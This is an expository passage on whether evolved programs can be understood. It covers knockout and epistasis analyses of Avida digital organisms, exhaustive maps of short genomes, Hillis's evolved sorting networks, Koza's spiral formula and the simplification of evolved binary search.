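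Each organism in this experiment lived on its own grid with a path of food. A sensing instruction returned 0 on a straight part of the path, 2 where the path turned right, 4 where it turned left, and -1 off the path. Two of the four possible paths had only right turns and two had only left turns. Food on the path increased an organism's processor time, and stepping off reduced the gain. The end of the path had no special cue, so the researchers assumed that an organism could find it only by stepping off.

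In one of 50 populations, an organism did better. On the right-turn paths, it turned round at the end and walked back without ever stepping off. When the researchers extended one of these paths, the organism turned round before reaching the new end, which suggested that it was measuring distance.

The researchers recorded every instruction the organism executed, along with the contents of its registers and its position on the grid. The genome has 185 instructions, and a loop of 16 counts the organism's steps. On a right-turn path, the organism takes one step on each pass through the loop and adds 1 to a register. The loop ends when this register equals a second one. The second register holds 128, which comes from an instruction that reads its own position in the genome. The count starts at 1, so the loop ends after 127 steps. Both right-turn paths had 127 steps after the third turn.

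On a left-turn path, the same loop counts turns instead. The sensing instruction puts a 4 in the second register, and a jump uses the same 4 to skip four instructions, including the one that moves the organism. The organism turns four times on the spot and leaves the loop. These turns compensate for four more turns in the code that follows, so the organism ends up facing along the path.

The researchers also knocked out each of the 16 instructions and tested the organism on both kinds of path. Six instructions were necessary on both, six only on right-turn paths, two only on left-turn paths, and two on neither. The instruction that adds 1 to the count was necessary only on left-turn paths, which was puzzling because the organism counts its steps on right-turn paths.

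The execution traces showed that without the counting instruction, the organism missed the second turn on a right-turn path and soon wandered off. The two registers then both happened to hold 0, so the loop ended anyway and the organism reproduced, though at a much lower metabolic rate. On a left-turn path, it stayed in the loop forever and never reproduced. The knockout table had therefore recorded the instruction as unnecessary on right-turn paths, even though removing it ruined the behaviour there. A knockout result depends on what the experimenter counts as success, and someone who had only the table would have misunderstood what the instruction does.

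Along the line of descent, parts of the loop arose within the first 400 generations without any immediate benefit. Some 1,200 generations later, three simultaneous mutations lowered fitness to about 97 per cent of the parent's but created most of the sequence that now controls the loop. The loop had reached its final form by about generation 8,700, yet organisms still failed on right-turn paths. The first success came around generation 9,600, when a mutation inserted one instruction ahead of the loop and moved the position-reading instruction to position 128. The mutant's parent had the same loop one place earlier in the genome and failed, which is also good evidence that the position sets the distance.

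### Replaying evolution from each ancestor

A line of descent contains every mutation that led to a trait, but it does not show which of them made the trait likely. Researchers can estimate this by starting new populations from successive ancestors and counting how often the trait evolves. They used this method after one population of Lenski's bacteria unexpectedly evolved the ability to digest citrate, reviving frozen samples from different times. None of the populations restarted from early samples evolved the ability, but some restarted from later ones did.

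In Avida, researchers can restart evolution from every genotype in the lineage. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) did this for a simple form of learning in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*. Their organisms also followed a path, but the cues for left and right were random numbers that each organism received at birth, so its genome could not encode them. Every path had a left turn before the first right turn. The best strategy was to store the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treat any other as "right".

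Only 16 of 200 populations ended with organisms that learned in this way. Ferguson and Ofria selected four of them, mostly because their lines of descent were short, and started about 50 new populations from every fiftieth step in those lines. They then did the same for every step in the stretch where the chance of learning rose most. Each new population ran for as long as had remained in the original run. They define a genotype's potentiation as the share of its new populations that evolved learning.

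In each line, one step stood out.

| Line | Step | Effect on fitness at the time | Change in potentiation | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | None | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | 104 | Beneficial | From 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | 279 | Harmful | Rose by 64 points | 26 |
| D | 548 | None | Rose by 50 points | 8 |

With 50 populations per step, chance could easily shift the figure by 10 points, but it is very unlikely to shift it by 36, the smallest of the four jumps. Later replay experiments with more statistical power also found such mutations in every line examined. The mutations were hard to recognise when they occurred because their immediate effects ranged from harmful to beneficial.

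Ferguson and Ofria then examined the code by hand. The clearest case is line C. Before step 279, the organism told left from right by checking which of two numbers was smaller, which worked only if its number for "left" happened to be the smaller one. The mutation at step 279 replaced this check with a test of whether two numbers were equal. At first the change destroyed what learning the organism had, but a mutation six steps later combined with it to produce a large improvement, and reliable learning followed.

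Line A shows that a population can also lose potential without losing fitness. At step 432 the chance of learning rose above 50 per cent, probably because of a new comparison that had no effect at the time but later became part of the learning code. The organism also had unused code that stored the number for "left". Over the next 50 steps, mutations destroyed this code and the chance fell to 20 per cent. Selection could not preserve the code because it was not yet useful.

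Some of the analysis remained incomplete. In line B, 34 further mutations changed the algorithm before learning appeared, and Ferguson and Ofria write that the route was too complicated to break down in their paper. They suspect that the mutation helped by making the organism skip a section of code. In line D, they could not work out what two earlier mutations did to the algorithm. They could show only that these mutations raised the number of learning genotypes reachable within two mutations from 324 to over 900.

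### What a successful dissection yields

The researchers in all of these studies had complete access to their organisms, which made the experiments possible. But to work out what a part of an organism did, they had to change the organism and run it again. Their results apply to a particular environment and measure of success, as the counting instruction shows. The results also show what the finished organism needs, which can differ from what its ancestors needed.

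The best explanations are much shorter than the genomes they describe, and anyone can check them against the code. For example, the parasite lacks a copying routine and runs its neighbour's, and the step counter walks until its count equals the position of one of its own instructions. Lenski and colleagues' knockouts gave the most systematic attribution, but no comparable explanation of EQU.

These cases probably make dissection look easier than it is. Ray's parasite differs by only one bit from a program he wrote, and Ferguson and Ofria chose short lineages because replaying long ones took too much computation. The step counter attracted attention because its behaviour was unusual. Researchers have not reported how often they could dissect evolved organisms picked at random.

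Understanding the step counter also makes it possible to predict some failures, such as the organism turning back too early on a lengthened right-turn path. But Grabowski and colleagues had seen this happen before they knew the mechanism, and other failures were less obvious. On a long, unfamiliar right-turn path, the organism walked to the end and appeared to succeed. The trace showed that it was stuck in the counting loop and never reproduced, because the pattern of turns at the start of the path differed from the one it had evolved with.

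Predicting what an organism's descendants will become is even harder. Ferguson and Ofria found the important mutations only by evolving dozens of new populations from each ancestor, and they found no common feature that would have identified those mutations in advance.

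## What do single knockouts miss, and can every variant be tested?

The knockout table for the step counter was misleading because of what counted as success, but single knockouts can mislead even when the measure of success is good. Each tests the organism without one instruction while all the others are still in place. If another instruction can do the same job, the knockout seems to have no effect.

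Suppose an organism has two instructions, A and B, and either of them is enough to copy its genome.

| Variant | Does it reproduce? |
|---|---|
| Intact | Yes |
| Without A | Yes |
| Without B | Yes |
| Without A and B | No |

The organism needs at least one of the two instructions, but only the double knockout shows this. Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that it needs neither. If a third instruction could also copy the genome, every double knockout would look harmless too, and only the triple knockout would be fatal. A researcher does not know in advance how many substitutes a function has, so no fixed number of simultaneous knockouts is certain to be enough.

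Testing every combination of knockouts would remedy this, but it is practical only for short genomes. A genome of 50 instructions has 50 single knockouts, 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2) and 19,600 triples. Each instruction can be present or missing, so there are 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. A thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would need 13 days to test them all. For a genome of 100 instructions, the same machines would need about 40 trillion years.

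### How instructions interact

Testing all the pairs is easy by comparison, and it already reveals a great deal. Adami, Qian and colleagues (2011), in *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks*, did this for 138 Avida genomes along one line of descent. They compared the fitness of each double knockout with what the two single knockouts would predict. If two instructions act independently, their effects multiply: when removing one leaves 80 per cent of the organism's fitness and removing the other leaves 50 per cent, removing both should leave 40 per cent. The measure of epistasis is

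ε = ln (w<sub>ij</sub> w<sub>0</sub> / w<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub>)

where w<sub>0</sub> is the fitness of the intact organism, w<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>j</sub> are its fitness without one instruction or the other, and w<sub>ij</sub> is its fitness without both. An ε of zero means the instructions do not interact.

Redundancy makes ε negative. If removing A or B alone has no effect but removing both leaves 1 per cent of the fitness, ε is ln 0.01, or -4.6. If the double mutant dies, which geneticists call "synthetic lethality", its fitness is zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula works only if the researcher assigns the double mutant a small fitness instead.

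Positive values of ε are more common in Avida. Suppose an organism needs two instructions to perform EQU, an operation that multiplies its speed by 32. Losing either instruction cuts its fitness to about 1/32. Losing both has no further effect, because the organism can't perform EQU without either one. Multiplying the effects of the two single knockouts gives an expected fitness of 1/1,024, but the double knockout gives 1/32, so ε is ln 32, or about 3.5.

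Adami and colleagues counted only pairs with an ε above 2 or below -2, which means that the double knockout was more than 7.4 times as fit as predicted, or less than 13.5 per cent as fit. The 50-instruction ancestor had no such pairs, but the last genome in the line had 610, about 40 per cent of the 1,540 pairs that its 56 instructions form. The cut-off must have excluded many weaker interactions. For example, two instructions that serve only an operation that doubles speed have an ε of ln 2, or about 0.7.

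These interactions help with attribution, because groups of connected instructions often mark out a block of code with one function. But they also mean that adding up the losses from single knockouts can't show how much each instruction contributes to a function. Removing any one of the 35 instructions that Lenski and colleagues found necessary for EQU eliminates the whole operation, so the sum counts the same function 35 times. When instructions are redundant, removing any one of them causes no loss, so the sum is zero even though the function depends on them.

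*Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 1999) was the most extensive early study of interactions. It compared simple organisms, which evolution had selected only for fast replication, with complex ones that also performed mathematical operations. Each organism was given millions of single and multiple random mutations, which could replace an instruction with any other. Interactions were common, and mutants were usually fitter than the separate effects of their mutations predicted, especially among the complex organisms. The complex organisms were also more robust, since the average single mutation harmed them less.

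Wilke and Adami (2001), in *Interaction between directional epistasis and average mutational effects*, describe the data in more detail. There were 174 genomes. Half came from 87 separate experiments in a complex environment, and the other half came from moving those organisms to an environment that favoured simple genomes and letting them adapt. For each genome, the 1999 study had fitted a curve to the average fitness after n mutations:

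w(n) = e<sup>-αn<sup>β</sup></sup>

The first parameter, α, reflects the average harm done by one mutation. The second, β, shows whether further mutations do as much harm as the first (β = 1), less (β < 1) or more (β > 1). If an organism keeps 70 per cent of its fitness on average after one mutation, it keeps 24 per cent after four when β is 1, but 34 per cent when β is 0.8.

A curve like this is a summary that does not identify which instructions interact. β can be exactly 1 even when there are many interactions, if the harmful and protective ones balance. Wilke and Adami also found that α and β are linked. The number of working genomes is fixed, so a genome with unusually many of them close by has fewer further away. An organism that tolerates single mutations very well therefore tends to lose some of that advantage as mutations accumulate. Among the complex organisms, the link might only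 reflect differences in genome length, which ranged from 20 to 314 instructions. But it was stronger among 48 simple organisms that all had 14 to 16 instructions.

### When removing a part exposes a fault

A single knockout can also make a part look more important than it is. Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, found an extreme case in a simple game. A team of characters attacks opponents on a grid, and one gene encodes each character's fixed list of actions. Evolution can add, remove and change genes, and in some versions of the game teammates can hit each other. Walsh measured each gene's contribution by removing its character and seeing how far the team's score fell.

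As the number of genes grew, the average contribution usually declined, because more characters shared the same work. In one set of conditions, where new genes began as copies and all the characters started from the same square, the average fell at first and then rose. In some runs, removing one gene lowered the team's score by more than the maximum score.

This happened because the game stops once the opponents are beaten. Without one of its characters, a team takes longer to win, so the others continue into parts of their action lists that they had never reached. Some of those actions hit teammates, and the score can drop below zero. Selection had not removed these actions because the game had always ended before they were used. Most of the loss therefore came from the other genes, whose faults had no effect while the missing gene was present.

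The same effect could easily occur in digital organisms. If a jump skips over damaged code, for instance, knocking out the jump makes the organism run that code, and the table then lists the jump as essential. However, Walsh's characters are not self-replicating programs, and the game does not show how common the effect is in digital organisms.

### Effects too small to detect

A cryptic site is a position in the genome that contributes to fitness but shows no detectable effect when a researcher knocks it out alone. This can happen because the site is redundant with another or because its effect is too small for the experiment to measure.

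In Avida, a researcher can often calculate an organism's fitness by running it alone. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) describes a multicellular system where this is not possible because fitness depends on the neighbours. The cells gather resources on a grid, exchange messages and form groups. The researchers first disabled instructions one after another. After each knockout, they ran the altered strain beside the original on a grid of 100 tiles for 2,048 time steps. They reversed the knockout if the resource levels differed at all; otherwise, they kept it and went on to the next instruction.

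Twenty-one of the knockouts that passed this test were not neutral, because the altered strains were significantly less fit when they competed directly with the original. The researchers suspected that the first test had been too small or too short for the instructions to have a visible effect.

Competition also has a limit, because even two identical strains rarely tie. The researchers ran 20 contests between identical strains to measure this variation, and counted a knockout as significant only if its result fell outside the range that would contain 98 per cent of such contests. This test would miss an instruction whose effect was too small to fall outside that range, although natural selection might still preserve it over thousands of generations.

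Their procedure would also miss a redundant pair of instructions, A and B. In the first stage the knockouts accumulated, so once A was removed, B would be necessary and would be kept. But in the second stage the researchers tested each remaining instruction by removing it alone from the original organism, where A was still present. Removing B would then make no difference, so neither instruction would appear in the final count.

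Moreno and colleagues did allow for the possibility that a cell needs a sensor reading to be present but doesn't use the information in it, much as the step counter used an instruction's position simply as a number. Disabling the sensor would harm such a cell and wrongly suggest that it was responding to its surroundings. The researchers therefore swapped readings between a cell's processors instead of disabling the sensors. Each processor still received a plausible reading, but the wrong one, so a loss of fitness meant that the content mattered. They tested messages in a similar way, by sending them back to the processor they came from.

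Researchers can estimate how many cryptic sites a genome has without identifying them all. If knocking out 50 apparently useless instructions together harms the organism, some of them must matter. Researchers can look for redundancy by repeating the cumulative procedure in different random orders. An instruction that is necessary in some orders but not in others probably has a substitute. Researchers have also analysed evolved neural networks using the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over many combinations of missing parts.

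The first tests of three knockout-based estimates used artificial genomes in which the experimenter had set the effect of every site, so the right answers were known. The estimates matched the true numbers well in these limited tests. But artificial genomes are an easier test than evolved organisms, whose instructions can interact in ways nobody built into the model.

### Testing every possible genome

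If genomes are short enough, researchers can test every possible program instead of estimating. Avida's 26 instructions allow 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, programs of length eight. C G, LaBar and colleagues ran all of them and found 914 that could replicate themselves (*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, 2017). C G and Adami did the same for programs of nine instructions (*Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, 2021).

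| Length | Possible programs | Self-replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.0 billion | 0 |
| 8 | 209 billion | 914 |
| 9 | 5.43 trillion | 36,171 |

Such a map contains the result of replacing any instruction, or any combination of instructions, with any others in the language. It does not contain knockouts like those of Adami and colleagues, which use an inert instruction that is not among the language's 26. But it would still reveal a redundant pair, because it includes every program in which both instructions in the pair have been replaced.

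In the map of programs eight instructions long, all 914 replicators contain the three instructions that allocate memory, copy an instruction and split off the offspring. They fall into two types with different characteristic pairs of neighbouring instructions, and no single change turns one type into the other. Linking replicators that differ by one instruction produces 41 separate clusters. Twenty of these each contain a single program, while the four largest contain almost three quarters of the replicators.

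The replicators with nine instructions varied widely in their tolerance of mutations. Each has 225 possible single changes (nine positions with 25 alternatives each). The most robust replicator survived 74 of them, and the least robust survived none. Some were more than four changes away from any other replicator.

C G and Adami use the counts to measure how much information replication requires. If every program of eight instructions could replicate, none of its positions would have to contain anything in particular. If only one program could, all eight would be fixed. With 914 replicators the figure is

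8 - log<sub>26</sub> 914 ≈ 5.9

so replication takes up about as much information as 5.9 fully specified instructions. An earlier random sample of a billion programs had contained six replicators, which gave an estimate of 5.8. Sampling had therefore been good enough to estimate how rare replicators are, but it could not show how they were connected.

Even a complete map covers only the conditions tested. C G and colleagues examined each program in isolation, and a similar survey of Tierra would have listed Ray's 45-instruction parasite as unable to replicate. The map also did not show what the 914 replicators could evolve into, so the researchers evolved ten populations from each. Only one of the two types of replicator ever evolved any of the nine logic operations.

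### Sampling a space that is too large

Each additional instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by 26. C G and colleagues estimated that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would take about 50,000 years to search all programs of 15 instructions. Most evolved organisms in the previous section were far longer than 15 instructions.

In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) studied genomes of 100 instructions. About 3.14 × 10<sup>141</sup> such genomes are possible. They defined an organism's phenotype (its set of observable traits) as which of Avida's nine logic operations it performs. This allows only 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, phenotypes, so enormous numbers of genomes must have the same phenotype.

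Finding 1,000 genomes that could replicate took 1.5 billion random attempts, and none of the 1,000 performed any logic operation. The researchers then tested every variant that differed from one of these organisms by a single change, 2.5 million in total, and found only 13 phenotypes. They estimated that organisms that perform only EQU are about 10<sup>11</sup> times rarer than replicators that perform no operations, so finding one at random would take roughly 10<sup>17</sup> attempts.

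They therefore used evolution to search, starting a population from each of the 1,000 replicators and rewarding logic operations until the populations stopped producing new phenotypes. Together the populations produced all 512, although two phenotypes appeared in only one population each. For each phenotype, the researchers then started from one example and made 1,000 random walks through the space of genomes, accepting only changes that left the organism's abilities intact. The resulting 512,000 genomes make up about half of the database that Ortega and Fortuna later described.

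For every phenotype, the sample contained two genomes that differed at all 100 positions. A search for shared sequences found none that could identify a particular operation, or even the ability to replicate. An instruction's effect depends on the instructions around it, so an explanation of how one organism performs EQU may not help explain how another does.

Fortuna and colleagues found that organisms with more complex phenotypes tolerated fewer single changes, which seems to contradict the 1999 finding that complex organisms are more robust. A likely explanation is the difference in genome length. Fortuna and colleagues gave every organism 100 instructions, while the complex organisms in the 1999 study were often much longer than the simple ones. A longer genome can contain more code that does nothing, and mutations there are harmless. When Fortuna and colleagues deleted instructions one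 at a time until no more could be removed, the organisms that performed harder operations kept more instructions.

Evolved genomes may not be typical of all genomes with the same abilities. To check this, the researchers estimated how common each phenotype is from the evolved genomes and compared the results with the random sample. The two agreed closely, but the comparison covered only the 13 phenotypes found among the neighbours of the random replicators, because the random sample had no data on the rare ones.

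### How much of a genome's neighbourhood is testable

The limit is less severe for someone who wants to understand one organism. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) describes the usual compromise of testing all of an organism's single and double mutants and sampling those with more mutations. A genome of 100 instructions has 2,500 single mutants, about 3.1 million double mutants and 2.5 billion triple mutants. According to the paper, the approach works best when an organism's fitness does not depend on the other organisms around it.

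Researchers who test only knockouts can cover every combination in longer genomes, because each position then has one alternative instead of 25. The survey of nine-instruction programs ran 5.43 trillion of them, more than the 4.4 trillion combinations of knockouts in a genome of 42 instructions. Longer programs take longer to run, so this comparison understates the work, but testing every combination is still feasible for some real organisms. Ray's organism with the unrolled loop has 36 instructions and 69 billion combinations, about a third of the number of programs in the eight-instruction survey. The step counter, with 185 instructions, has about 5 × 10<sup>55</sup> combinations, which is far too many to test.

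For genomes of that size, a researcher has to assume that most untested combinations have no unexpected effects. C G and Adami write that analysing larger spaces will require approximations that ignore interactions among many sites at once. Those interactions matter when an organism has several substitutes for the same function. Reading the code or following its execution may reveal such substitutes, as it revealed the step counter's hidden failure, and can suggest which untested combinations are worth trying.

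## Can a program be fully readable and still not be understood?

Reading an evolved program helps only if the reader can work out what the code is doing. The computer scientist Danny Hillis led the team that built the Connection Machine, an early computer with tens of thousands of processors, and used it to evolve programs that sorted numbers. In a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he says he could see every line of these programs and knew they sorted perfectly, but "couldn't explain how they worked".

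Hillis thinks people understand things by turning them into causes and effects, which he compares to storytelling. He suspects that this works mostly for simple, engineered or social things, and that some working things have no understandable story. He also gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped its few hundred neurons and the connections between them but still cannot explain how its nervous system works. The sorting programs are a stronger example because a program listing is complete, unlike a wiring diagram, which omits much of what happens inside a living neuron.

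### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports an experiment with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. Hillis chose networks for 16 numbers because they had a history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and Green found one with 60 later that year.

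Each genome in the experiment held two versions of a list of 60 comparisons. The network made a comparison once where the versions agreed and made both where they differed, so it could have from 60 to 120 comparisons, and it could grow before it shrank. Most of the shortest known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis put these into every genome at the start and filled in the rest at random.

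Populations of 65,536 networks evolved for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation, the software tested the networks on a sample of lists, kept the better half, recombined their genomes and added mutations. The best network had 65 comparisons. Populations tended to get stuck on fairly good networks, and most test lists soon became too easy to distinguish good networks from better ones.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists that scored a point for every list the network at the same location failed to sort. When a flawed network became common, lists that exposed its flaw spread as well. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014) raised the proven lower bound from 51 to 53, but nobody had yet found a network with fewer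 than 60.

These networks are very probably the programs Hillis had in mind in 2016. In another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, he says "those sorting programs" became much better when he evolved test cases alongside them, as happened in the 1990 experiment. A sorting network is also easy to write as a program, with one line for each comparison.

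An earlier version of the remark fits less well. In *Close to the Singularity*, a 1995 book chapter, Hillis describes programs that sort words alphabetically. They begin as random instructions and exchange subroutines, and the computer saves the best 10 per cent instead of the best half. This may be another experiment or a simplified account of the same one. In the book *Out of Control*, the journalist Kevin Kelly also describes sorters that start as random instructions, but the result he reports, one step longer than the shortest known, is clearly the 61-comparison network.

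### Correct but unexplained

A smaller network shows what Hillis was missing. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) notes that the smallest possible network for sorting four numbers has five comparisons. In the version below, each comparison puts the smaller number on the line with the lower label.

| Lines compared | What the comparison achieves |
|---|---|
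| 1 and 2 | Orders the first pair |
| 3 and 4 | Orders the second pair |
| 1 and 3 | Puts the smallest of the four on line 1 |
| 2 and 4 | Puts the largest of the four on line 4 |
| 2 and 3 | Orders the two that remain |

The left column is the whole program, and the right column explains it. Hillis's 61 comparisons are just as readable as the left column, since every line has the same form and there are no loops or jumps, but he had no explanation to put in the right column.

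He could still be certain that the network worked. According to the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort every sequence of numbers. To see why, suppose a network fails on some list and leaves a 7 ahead of a 4. Replace every number in the original list that is 4 or less with a 0, and every larger number with a 1. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so the 0s and 1s take the same routes through the network as the numbers they replaced. Some numbers that differed are now equal, but exchanging equal values changes nothing. The output therefore has a 1 ahead of a 0, so the network also fails on a sequence of 0s and 1s.

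For 16 inputs there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, sequences of zeros and ones, compared with about 20.9 trillion possible orders of 16 different numbers. Running the 61-comparison network on all 65,536 takes about 4 million comparisons, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second. The network sorts every one correctly, which proves that it works for any input. The zero-one principle explains why these tests are enough, but not why this particular network passes them.

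Knockouts do not supply the missing explanation either. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to improve on the smallest known sorting network for 31 inputs, which has 180 comparisons. A checking program confirmed that a 180-comparison network sorted all 2<sup>31</sup> sequences, about 2.1 billion. The agent's software also deleted each comparison in turn, and none of the shortened networks sorted everything. People could already explain the record network, because it came from a general method for merging sorted lists, with one input removed. But the same two checks could give the same results for a network that nobody could explain.

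The explanation becomes more useful as the networks grow. Each extra input doubles the number of tests, so a computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to check a network with 64 inputs. The argument for the merging method applies to networks of any size. In the 1995 chapter, Hillis says he knows his program will work because he tests it. Testing can show whether a 16-input network works, but a program that alphabetises lists of any length would always have lists left to test.

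### Koza's two spirals

Evolved formulas can be hard even to read. In *A Genetic Approach to the Truck Backer Upper Problem* (1992), the computer scientist John Koza applied genetic programming to a standard test for neural networks, which is to decide from a point's x and y coordinates which of two intertwined spirals it lies on. According to *Out of Control*, he began with 10,000 random formulas, which bred by swapping branches until one classified all of the roughly 200 points correctly.

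The formula consists of x, y, a few constants, arithmetic, sines and a test with four parts. The test returns the third part if the first is no larger than the second, and otherwise returns the fourth. Tests are nested several levels deep. One near the start amounts to "if 2y ≤ x + y, take x - y; otherwise take 2y". Its condition simplifies to y ≤ x. About halfway through, the same test appears again with y in place of the first 2y. It looks almost identical, but its condition means x ≥ 0.

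Other parts of the formula are clutter. It includes y divided by y, which is always 1 (in genetic programming, dividing by zero usually returns 1), and it repeats one fragment, the sine of x divided by the sum of two constants, four times. If only the sign of the result determines which spiral a point belongs to, the outermost sine is also unnecessary. The value inside it is already a sine, so it lies between -1 and 1, and taking the sine of such a number never changes its sign.

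Kelly writes that almost any school algebra student could describe the two spirals in one line. This is roughly true if the student may use a point's distance r from the centre and its angle φ. For evenly spaced spirals, the sign of cos(φ - r/a), where a sets how tightly they wind, shows which spiral the point is on. But calculating r and φ from x and y takes a square root and an arctangent, and the evolved formula contains neither. Evolution could have found the short formula directly only if Koza had included both among the building blocks.

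Kelly calls the evolved formula incomprehensible, but he also reports that Koza eventually worked out how it functioned by tracing its ancestors. The formula reached the answer by a long detour. Ancestors help because a new formula usually differs from a parent by one swapped branch, so a reader can see what each swap changed. This is harder than tracing descent in Avida, because swapping branches gives most formulas two parents.

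### Why evolved code is hard to read

Some of the clutter is inactive code, which has no effect on the result. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a number in a list. One of these programs repeatedly changes a variable that has no influence on the answer. A related problem is bloat, in which programs grow without improving. One common explanation is that inactive code protects programs, because a mutation or swap that lands in it does no harm. Programs with a lot of inactive code therefore have more offspring that still work.

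Reused parts can also confuse readers. When evolution copies a fragment elsewhere, the copy may play a different role there, as with the repeated test in the spiral formula. In Avida, most of the instructions that one organism needed for EQU also served other operations, so a single label would not describe them. Reuse can help if the copies remain identical and the program refers to them by name. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (2025) describes a system that evolves formulas with reusable parts, and notes that a reader has to understand such a part only once.

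All of this happens because nothing selects for clarity. A typical fitness test measures only what the program does. If a piece of code produces an error, evolution may add another piece that cancels the error instead of removing the first. This process tends to produce code like Tierra's unrolled loop, with its useless jump and disguised subtraction.

### Shortening the code

Simplifying an evolved program can reveal how it works. Wolfson and colleagues evolved programs to search sorted lists in too few steps to look at every number. In 35 of 50 runs, evolution produced a program that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 numbers. These programs had between 42 and 244 nodes, where a node is a single function, variable or constant. The researchers simplified one of them by hand from 50 nodes to 14 and found that it was a form of binary search, the standard method of repeatedly halving the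 range that could contain the number.

On each pass, the simplified program compares its target with the number in the middle of the range. If the target is larger, the program moves the lower end of the range to the middle and takes the upper end as its current answer. Otherwise, it moves the upper end to the middle and takes the middle as its current answer. Taking the upper end covers a special case, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the program is looking for 20 in the list 10, 20, 30, 40, with positions numbered from 0. The first pass narrows the range to positions 0 and 1. The middle of that range rounds down to position 0, which holds 10, so the program would miss position 1 if it did not take the upper end.

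Someone who understands this can show that the program works for lists of any length, which no number of tests could establish. The tests can also miss rare errors. In seven other runs, the best program failed on only one number in each list, usually the first or last, and was right 99.96 per cent of the time.

Simplifying a program by hand is slow, and automating it has limits. Wolfson and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two pieces of code always have the same effect, and that a shorter program may still be hard to understand. Their tool compares programs from separate runs and groups fragments with similar structures, assuming that a task that keeps recurring is probably essential. This approach might not work well in Avida, where Fortuna and colleagues found genomes that had the same abilities but differed at every position.

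Experimenters can also reward short programs during evolution, a practice called parsimony pressure. When Koza did this from the start of a run, he got simple but mediocre solutions. He had some evidence that it works better to reward shortness only after evolution has found a working program. A likely reason is that improvements often need spare code. In the lineage of Avida organisms that Ferguson and Ofria studied, initially useless code later became part of the learning algorithm. Sorting networks also sometimes have to grow before they can improve, and Hillis designed his genomes to allow this.

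Koza thought people overrated parsimony and called it a "human esthetic". Wolfson and colleagues left parsimony out, partly because others had reported that it did harm and partly to be able to analyse code of any size. Even where parsimony works, short code is not always clear, because removing everything superfluous can leave instructions that each do several jobs. The merging method gives a 16-input sorting network with 63 comparisons that anyone can explain by the general rule, while Hillis had no explanation for his network of 61.

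### Measuring what people understand

Researchers often use program size as a stand-in for interpretability because it is easy to count. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (2025) does so for evolved rules that schedule appointments, on the grounds that smaller rules are easier for a person to work through. The method also repairs formulas whose units do not match, such as one that adds a time to a number of patients. This should make the rules more meaningful, but it also makes them larger and therefore, by the paper's measure, less interpretable.

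*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) applies a stricter test to rules for packing items into containers, which earlier researchers had evolved with a language model and described as interpretable. The test is whether someone who read a rule could have predicted that it would beat a standard method. One rule was fairly easy to understand. Another was perfectly readable, but understanding it took expertise in scheduling, several failed attempts and several rounds of experiments.

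Language models can also write the missing explanation. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes a system that turns evolved scheduling formulas into plain-English reports, with a detailed version for experts and a summary for others. A fluent report can be wrong, so someone still has to check it against the formula, for example by using the report to predict what the formula will do in a new case.

A more direct approach is to ask the people who read the programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) asked users to rate, on a seven-point scale, a baseline tool and a new tool for following and steering the evolution of programs.

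| What users rated | New tool (median) | Baseline (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an individual program's algorithm | 6 | 5 |
| Understanding how the population evolved | 6 | 5 |
| Locating something abnormal | 7 | 5 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.5 | 5.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. They suggest that a better display makes evolved programs less tiring to study and gives people more confidence that they understand them. But these are self-ratings, and people can feel that they understand a program when they don't. A stronger test would have users predict a program's output or the effect of removing a particular line.

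### Impossible to explain, or not yet explained?

Hillis could not explain his networks, but they may still have an explanation. His 1990 paper includes a diagram of the 61-comparison network but no analysis of how it sorts, because he was trying to improve the evolutionary process. People who made the effort have explained other evolved code. Koza worked out the spiral formula, Wolfson and colleagues uncovered a binary search, and Ray worked out the unrolled loop.

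These successes may give too hopeful a picture. Wolfson and colleagues chose a problem that first-year students learn to solve, and they limited the number of steps so tightly that a successful program almost had to use some form of binary search. They could therefore recognise the method once they had simplified the program, which would not be possible if a program used an unfamiliar method. Researchers are also more likely to publish an explanation than a failure to find one.

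Hillis's suspicion is much harder to confirm, because someone would have to show that no explanation of why the program works is shorter than the program itself. Years of failed attempts to find one would not prove that. Still, he could be right about his networks. The later comparisons may just happen to sort every case that the earlier ones leave unsorted, with no principle that covers many cases at once. The 65,536 tests would then be about as close to an explanation as anyone could get, and they are far longer than the network.

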